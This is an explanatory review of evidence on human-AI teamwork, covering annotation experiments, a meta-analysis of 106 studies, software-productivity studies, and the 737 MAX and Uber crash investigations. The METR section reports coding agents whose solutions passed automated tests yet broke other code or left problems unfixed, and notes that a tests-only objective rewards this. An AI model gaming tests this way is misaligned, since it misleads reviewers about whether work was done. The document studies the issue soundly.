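F1 weights precision and recall equally, so a system with 98% precision and 89% recall scores about 93%, the same as a system with the figures reversed. But correcting the two systems' errors takes very different amounts of work. An annotator can delete a false face's whole track through the video with two mouse clicks, but has to add a missed face by drawing a box and adjusting it over many frames. If deleting a false track took five seconds and adding a missed face took two minutes, an AI could add up to 23 false tracks for each extra face it found and still save the annotator time.

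The "restrained" AI kept only face detections with a confidence of at least 0.8. The "zealous" AI kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.01, then removed duplicates and any track shorter than ten frames. Both used the same face detector, but different software to follow faces from frame to frame. The researchers had designed the zealous AI's tracker after watching recordings of annotators, who spent most of their time fixing a small fraction of bad suggestions. The researchers also tried labelling suggestions "certain" or "uncertain", but dropped the labels because annotators found them confusing.

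Seventy-eight professional annotators took part, in three groups of 26 with similar average experience. Each person annotated 24 half-minute videos, which took two to three weeks. One group worked without AI suggestions, and each of the other two reviewed suggestions from one of the systems.

| Group | F1 of the AI alone | F1 of the finished work | Hours per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 94.5% | 1.05 |
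| Restrained AI | 93.4% | 96.9% | 0.91 |
| Zealous AI | 90.9% | 96.8% | 0.73 |

A developer who chose by F1 would have picked the restrained AI, but the zealous AI's team finished with nearly the same F1 in 20% less time, and its recall was significantly higher. The restrained AI sped up only the more experienced annotators, while the zealous AI also helped novices. The time saving came from videos with several faces. The three groups took about equally long on easy videos with about one face at a time.

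This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because professionals did realistic work with two real systems and did better with the one that scored worse alone. But a developer might have achieved some of that advantage without considering the operator. Knowing only that missed faces were dangerous, the developer could have selected for recall instead of F1 and chosen the zealous AI. The developer would need to know about the annotators to predict that they would also work faster, and to know which false alarms to remove. The experiment also can't show how much of the zealous AI's speed advantage came from its lower confidence threshold and how much came from using a tracker designed for people.

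The measurements also have weaknesses. Xu and colleagues excluded 15% of the completion times, partly because the software's timer kept running when someone left a task open. They also built the answer key from the participants' own annotations, half of them made with AI suggestions, before an expert reviewed it. This might inflate the accuracy scores of the groups that had AI help, but it gives neither AI an obvious advantage over the other.

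### Losing the AI's help

After the first 24 videos, all three groups annotated another 12 without AI suggestions. People who had worked with the zealous AI were about as fast as those who had worked without AI throughout, but people who had worked with the restrained AI were slower on the hard videos, mainly because of the novices. Xu and colleagues conclude that pairing people with an AI designed to work alone could harm their skills.

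The results for recall are less favourable to the zealous AI. Both groups that had lost their AI produced more videos with unusually low recall than the group that had always worked by hand. This was clearest on hard videos in the group that had used the zealous AI, and again it was mostly due to novices. It therefore isn't clear that either AI left people's skills unharmed.

The group without AI had also spent the previous weeks practising the job that everyone now had to do. Some of the difference could arise because the people who had used AI had less practice at drawing boxes by hand, in which case almost any helpful AI would have the same effect.

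### Training on how people use advice

Xu and colleagues changed which suggestions people saw, but developers can also change the AI's stated confidence. Nalisnick and colleagues describe experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to do better when that confidence was skewed than when it was accurate. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, confidence scores helped people, but whether the scores were calibrated made no difference.

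Perhaps people discount advice, so an exaggerated 95% leads them to act as they should at 80%. If so, the benefit might not last, because people who discovered the exaggeration could discount the advice even more. Exaggeration would also help only people who give advice too little weight, and would make over-reliance worse in others.

*Designing Behavior-Aware AI* (2024) went further and trained the model on how people use advice. The reasoning resembles the threshold model's, in which the AI's accuracy matters only when the person accepts its answer. If people mostly follow advice when they are unsure, the AI's errors in those cases hurt the team more than errors in cases where people would have ignored it anyway. Training can therefore give more weight to errors in cases where people are unsure.

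Amin and colleagues call behaviour-aware AI a promising proof of concept. They note that it has produced some gains over the human or AI alone, but relies on strong assumptions, such as that people behave rationally. Those gains don't measure how much a team-trained model improves on one trained only for accuracy. In their simulation, that difference was just 1.8 percentage points of team accuracy.

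### Better AI and less effort

A more accurate AI may also change how hard people work. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, developed a formal model in which people have less reason to pay attention as the AI gets better. A person working with the best algorithm may then perform worse than one working with a weaker algorithm.

To see when this would happen, suppose that a person who pays attention catches half of the AI's errors and never overrules a correct answer, but that people pay attention only if doing so raises accuracy by at least 8 percentage points.

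| Accuracy of the AI alone | Gain from paying attention | Does the person pay attention? | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 points | Yes | 90% |
| 88% | 6 points | No | 88% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | No | 95% |

Teams with the 88% AI perform worse than teams with the 80% AI, but teams with the 95% AI perform best. A drop in effort therefore hurts the team only if it outweighs the improvement in the AI.

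To test his model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 résumés. He gave a randomly chosen subset of the recruiters an algorithm's recommendations. The data came from an international test of adult skills, according to a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Dell'Acqua could therefore check the recruiters' judgements against real test scores that weren't obvious from the applications.

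Big Think reports that recruiters with a higher-quality AI did worse than those with a lower-quality one. They spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the AI's recommendations blindly and didn't improve over time. Recruiters with the weaker AI were more alert and critical, and got better at using it. Mollick adds that the recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

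These descriptions are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Someone who follows an AI blindly does exactly as well as the AI. If the recruiters with the "high-quality" AI did that, then both the recruiters working alone and those with the weaker AI must have outperformed the better AI itself. It seems more likely that the recruiters with the better AI followed it often but not always, and overruled it at the wrong times. In that case, they would have done better by always following it.

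If recruiters overlook the AI's errors, their employer needs to keep them alert. But if they overrule correct advice without looking closely, the employer might get better decisions by letting the AI decide.

The experiment varied the AI's accuracy, not its training objective. It is still relevant to the claim because selecting an AI for accuracy alone is a task-only objective, and here that would apparently have produced the worse team. But installing a less accurate AI is a crude remedy. An employer could instead ask recruiters to judge each applicant before they see the AI's recommendation, which would keep them involved without making the AI less accurate.

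### The average of 106 experiments

Most experiments on human-AI teams compare the team with its members instead of comparing two AIs. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 such experiments in a preregistered review. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023 and narrowed 5,126 papers to 74 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the review contains 370 separate effects.

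Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation were 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 would mean that the team scored 2.3 points lower on average than its better member.

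The review found exactly that average for synergy, but it depended heavily on the task and the AI.

| Results | Number of effects | Synergy, *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| AI better than the person alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |
| Person better than the AI alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) |
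| Simple ("shallow") models | 107 | −0.59 (−0.85 to −0.33) |
| Deep learning | 198 | −0.02 (−0.27 to 0.24) |
| AI simulated by the researchers | 65 | −0.15 (−0.64 to 0.35) |

Teams still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), although this figure may be too high, as the researchers found signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helps. They found no such signs for synergy. A typical team did better than the person alone but not as well as its better member alone. The second result is only a tendency, since 44% of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy showed positive synergy, meaning that the team beat its better member. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in synergy across the review, so most of it reflects real differences between experiments.

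The average gain for creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines inspiration, where people are better, with routine elaboration, which the AI can handle. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision.

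When the person was better alone than the AI, teams beat both members. Simply blending the person's judgement with the AI's wouldn't explain this, because the team would then always fall somewhere between the two. One reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so the better judge usually had the final say only when that judge was the person.

Researchers have studied explanations and confidence scores intensively, but these made no statistically clear difference to synergy on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest paying more attention to how people and AI divide the work, but only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of a task in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI learned to classify images and to estimate how well a person would classify them, then sent each image to whichever was likely to do better. The team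 was 84% accurate, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch.

Hemmer and colleagues' AI was operator-aware because it modelled the person's abilities. The 9-point lead over the AI alone is encouraging, but part of it might come from having two different classifiers to choose from. To measure the value of training the AI with the person in mind, the researchers would need to compare this AI with one trained for its own accuracy and combined with a separate rule for dividing the images.

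### Explanations without feedback

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by Berger, Herzog and colleagues (2026), argues that these averages are too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study was a single session of 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether decisions were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback during the main task.

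The researchers reanalysed the 370 effects according to whether participants got feedback and whether the AI explained its advice. The table shows average synergy, with 95% credible intervals.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The only clear result in the table is the loss when people had explanations but no feedback. The two estimates with feedback are positive, but zero is well within their intervals. The difference between having and not having feedback was 0.60 in studies with explanations and 0.34 overall, and there was no clear difference in studies without explanations.

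Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check how reliable the AI is. Someone who reads a fluent explanation for a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong unless they get feedback, which may also teach them that a certain kind of explanation often accompanies errors. Learning from feedback can work well, since Marvin's players learned its errors entirely that way.

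However, none of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021), in which people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions, supplied 36 of the 98 effects from the ten studies that gave feedback. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the characteristics in the original review, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but differences that nobody recorded could still explain the results.

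The reanalysis may also underestimate how much people learn, because most of the studies with feedback reported only average scores, which mix people's first attempts with their last. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if they had useful information about when to trust it.

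If feedback has this effect, some of the poor results in the review are due more to how the experiments were run than to the AI. An employer could then improve a team by telling people how their decisions turned out, without changing the AI's objective.

### Why these averages don't test the claim

The review doesn't compare teams whose AIs had different objectives, so we can't tell from its average synergy of −0.23 how much retraining the AIs would help, if at all.

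A developer who chooses the system with the highest synergy can end up with a less accurate team. In Amin and colleagues' simulation, the two-model system had the most accurate team of the five, at 75.1%, but the lowest synergy, at −7.5 percentage points, because the system was so accurate alone. The single model trained for the team had a synergy of 5.8 points, but its team was only 70.9% accurate.

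Synergy can also hide a difference between two AIs. In the face-annotation study, people working without AI had a higher F1 than either AI alone, so both teams were measured against those people. Synergy in F1 was 2.4 points with the restrained AI and 2.3 points with the zealous one, although one saved annotators nearly 11 minutes more per video than the other.

Comparing subgroups of the review doesn't solve the problem, because although teams lost less with deep learning than with simpler models, the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and interfaces. The subgroup in which the AI alone outperformed people alone suggests how much there might be to gain. If those people had always followed the AI's advice, their synergy would have been zero instead of −0.54. An AI trained to make its good advice easier to recognise might recover some of that loss, but so might feedback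 or a rule about when people may overrule the AI.

A review could test the claim by collecting experiments in which the same kinds of people worked with two AIs on the same task, and averaging the difference in team performance. The experiments with Marvin and the face annotators at least roughly fit this description. So far there are too few such experiments, and their outcomes are too different, for an average to mean much.

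### Old systems and missing kinds of work

The AI systems in the review are old for such a fast-changing field. About 29% of the effects came from simple models and 18% from experiments in which researchers only pretended to have an AI. Generative AI is especially scarce, partly because the review required studies to report how well the AI would have done alone, and studies of generative AI's effect on people's work tended not to.

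Average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see this as a possible sign of progress, though much slower than progress in AI itself. The trend could also reflect changes in the tasks and models that researchers studied.

It's unclear how newer systems would change the average. As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and the review found that teams did worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people. Bean and colleagues' medical chatbots fit this pattern, since the models did far better alone than the people using them. But people also use newer systems for open-ended work, where the review found more promising results. A press release about the reanalysis, idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), suggests that chatbots could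 also help people learn by giving them personalised explanations and feedback.

The review also provides very little evidence about supervision. According to Berger and colleagues' classification, only two of the 370 effects involved a system that carried out its own solution unless a person vetoed it. None of the 370 involved people who had other tasks to do at the same time, as supervisors usually do, and all came from laboratory or online experiments rather than ordinary workplaces.

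## Studies of AI assistance at work

Software development is a good place to study whether an AI's gains on its own task reach the team's final output, because developers' tools record every step. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit and proposes finished work to colleagues in a pull request. If a reviewer approves, someone merges the changes into the project's main code. From time to time, the team packages the project as a release that people can install. AI coding tools were first used for the early steps, and people still do much of the work in the later ones.

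### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, as they adopted three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code under the developer's supervision. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request. The researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

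With all three tools, commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Autonomous agents can't release software themselves, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them, and the 30% comes from autocomplete and interactive agents alone. Those two tools raised commits by about 145%, still far more than they raised releases.

The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption at each stage of production.

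| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The release figures are the least reliable. They include only developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Among users of interactive agents, releases rose by 29% with Claude Code but hardly at all with GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex. Also, a release can contain one small fix or months of work, so counting releases may understate how much new software people receive.

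Developers who adopt a new tool may be starting a busy period, which would also raise their commits. To check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. Even if the whole Docker effect came from busy periods, most of the gain from interactive agents would remain.

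Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. By April 2026, developers were releasing about 100,000 new iPhone apps a month, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 before the increase began in 2025. But total use of each month's new apps, measured by the number of ratings in their first three months, did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and try new ones, but the data can't show which.

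### How human work limits the gain

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with people's effort. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by *A* and people's effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the work coming into it, and σ measures how easily more incoming work can replace human effort. If σ is below 1, incoming work and human effort are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

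The researchers chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. With these values, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and multiplying it by ten raises it by 59%. Beyond that, more code adds almost nothing, because output can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, times its original level. Applying the formula five times to the 228% increase in lines of code gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the measured 10%.

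The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the two values to match the same figures. Gains might also shrink along the chain for other reasons, such as AI writing verbose code that inflates the line count. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive.

The model treats review as a separate limit. Within a stage, the useful output of an AI agent is

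min(*a*, φ*h*)

where *a* is the amount the AI produces, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and φ is the amount they can review per hour. Suppose reviewers have ten hours and can check four pull requests an hour. If an agent produces 100 pull requests, only 40 are useful. An agent that works twice as fast adds nothing, but one whose work takes half as long to check raises the total to 80.

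This suggests how a task-only objective could limit a team's performance. Training an agent to solve more problems raises *a*, but once the agent writes code faster than reviewers can check it, raising *a* further helps only if the employer finds more reviewers or decides to review less. Training the agent to write code that people can check quickly would raise φ, which would help without either change.

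### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software company that did review code less. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

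The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, adjusted for changes that affected the whole company, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at only about 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

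The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that were merged as "essentially flat", although it gradually fell from 91% to 85%. On those figures, the average developer's unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to between six and seven. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are reassuring, but they would not reflect defects that nobody had found yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

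The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

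If the share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment.

This resembles the drop in effort that Dell'Acqua reported among recruiters with a better AI, but the reviewers may have had no choice, since a person with twice as many pull requests and the same working day has to spend less time on each or leave some unread. Some of the silent approvals may also have been correct, because an experienced reviewer can approve a simple change at a glance.

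AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. AI-written code may be harder to check, but the measured time includes waiting for busy colleagues, and developers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

### Code that passes tests but not review

The company's reviewers saw only what its developers chose to submit. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested more directly whether code that passes an automated test also satisfies the people responsible for a project. It used SWE-bench Verified, which developers have often used to rank coding agents. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent gets credit for a problem if its solution passes a set of automated tests.

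METR paid four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code. They decided whether to accept each solution or request changes, as they would in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests and couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or change their standards over time. METR therefore divided each AI's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

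Some of the rejected code was merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions passed the tests but broke something else in the project or failed to fix the original problem. An objective that rewards only passing tests gives an agent no reason to write clean code or follow conventions, and it can reward solutions that break other code or leave the problem unfixed.

The choice of test could also change which system a developer selects. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 much weaker than the Claude models on code quality. A developer who wanted to save reviewers' time but looked only at the automated scores would have missed this reason to choose a Claude model.

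METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their code after a reviewer comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. But each round of revision takes the reviewer's time, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

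### A trial that developers no longer wanted to join

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one.

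That result applies to tools from February to June 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. METR, which ran the trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In an update, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first study and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both intervals included zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

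METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

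METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tasks they disliked. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR (2026) summarised the new data as a sign of "material acceleration", but in the update itself METR called them very weak evidence about how much faster developers had become.

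Time saved is also an imperfect measure of what a team gains, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but if the display wasn't worth a week's work, the AI hasn't produced a week's worth of value. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers to measure how much more value they produced with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. The survey relies on people's own estimates, which were unreliable in METR's first trial.

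### Teamwork outside software

The software studies mostly measure what individual developers produce and provide little evidence about how colleagues work together. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) uses a preregistered field experiment, one whose plans the researchers recorded in advance, to examine three aspects of collaboration: performance, how people combine their expertise, and social engagement.

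These outcomes can move in different directions. An assistant that supplies a missing colleague's expertise could improve a person's work but also give them less reason to talk to that colleague. A count of finished work would include only the improvement. This matters at the company He and colleagues studied because developers learn from each other partly through code review. The share of pull requests there that received a written comment from a person fell.

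Field experiments on access to AI can also provide evidence against the strong claim that developers must model a team for an AI to be useful to it. They do this if they find that people perform better with a general-purpose assistant not trained for their team, though the team might have gained even more from an assistant trained with its members in mind.

### Workflow, incentives and skill

None of these studies compared AIs with different training objectives, so the objective is only one possible reason gains in writing code didn't fully carry over to the final output. The tools may not even have had task-only objectives, since companies commonly train general-purpose models partly on people's ratings of their answers.

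The way a company organises its work could explain much of the shortfall. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically unclear 12% in older ones, although developers had the same tools for both. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may have suited the AI better. Demirer advises employers to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages of production (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). These changes might remove the bottleneck without retraining the AI.

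Incentives are another explanation. The company's target rewarded merging pull requests but not finding mistakes in other people's, so reviewers had a reason to approve quickly regardless of the AI's objective. But the target alone can't explain the rise in output, because output changed little when the company announced the target and increased mainly as each developer began to use AI.

People's growing skill is harder to separate from improvements in the AI. A study by He and colleagues found that output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and reached twice its earlier level after nine months. The later growth could have been due to people learning to use the tools, but better models also came out during those months, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues think better models are the more likely explanation. Among the first developers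 to adopt Claude Code, the gain declined, then levelled off for several months, and rose sharply only after the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.5.

A direct test would randomly assign teams one of two versions of a coding agent, both trained from the same model, and give all teams the same review rules and targets. One version would be rewarded for passing tests. The other would also be rewarded for writing code that reviewers can check quickly and correctly, similar to how Sun and colleagues rewarded an assistant for saving simulated users effort. The employer would also have to plant some known errors in the code, because a fast review could mean that the reviewer approved the code without reading it.

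## Accident and incident investigations

The workplace studies measured ordinary output, so a rare disaster would hardly have changed their averages. Accident investigators start with a disaster and trace its causes. Their reports often record what a system's designers expected the operator to do, so readers can compare this with what the operator actually did. Of the four vehicle systems below, two used machine learning and two were conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote.

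| System | Technology | What designers expected of the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software | Conventional | Recognise a fault at once and correct it |
| Uber's automated test car | Machine learning, with fixed rules for emergency braking | Watch the road and take over in an emergency |
| Tesla's Autopilot | Machine learning to interpret camera images, with separate checks on the driver | Supervise constantly |
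| US Air Force ground-collision avoidance | Conventional | Possibly nothing, since the pilot may be unconscious |

The conventional systems were not trained, so they are not direct evidence about training objectives. But their designers also had to make assumptions about the operator, and a wrong assumption can be as harmful in a safety assessment as in a training simulator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

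The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down by adjusting the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. When the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, a reading above a threshold from either of two sensors was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

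The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it shouldn't. In the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), investigators list four assumptions that Boeing had made, in line with guidance from the aviation regulator:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
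- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedure they had memorised.

Boeing also had pilots face the problem in a simulator, but its engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a cause, such as a faulty sensor. A faulty sensor would also have set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Without these warnings, the pilots in the simulator had one clear problem to solve. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

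In October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other from the start of the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes. The crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The recorded data suggest that the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the emergency procedure required, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, the power was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

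The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew, and landed safely. That crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut power to the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return, and cut it again. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed. Because this includes the crew that landed safely, it is harder to blame the mismatch on the two crews that crashed being unusually poor.

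The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and that its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The finding therefore concerns the safety assessment and does not fully explain why the aircraft crashed.

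MCAS was a simple threshold rule, and Boeing had an explicit model of the pilot, so describing MCAS as an AI that ignored its operator is a later and poor interpretation. The model assumed that the pilot would face a single obvious fault. Tests with real pilots didn't expose this error because the test scenario left out the same alerts as the model. A developer who tests an AI with people could make the same mistake by giving them only clear-cut problems.

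The NTSB worried that manufacturers other than Boeing had relied on similar assumptions, because the official guidance allowed such assumptions. A joint study by the regulator and the industry had reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the regulator develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then require manufacturers to use them.

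### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself along a mapped route, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

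| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
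| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes over | Starts to steer |

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly. During that second, the system could check whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over. If the crash was still unavoidable within the system's braking limits, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

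This design depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

The missing alert probably made little difference to this operator, because she looked up about 0.2 seconds after it would have sounded. A useful alert would have had to come much earlier, but the system didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. The delay in braking may have mattered more. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and under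 that limit the impact speed would have fallen by only a few miles per hour.

Uber had several ways to guard against an inattentive operator but used them poorly or gave them up. Supervisors could watch recordings from the camera inside the car, but they rarely did. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Supervisors caught 18 other operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, but they usually checked only after somebody reported a possible violation. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car.

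Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes weren't designed to handle commands from both. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

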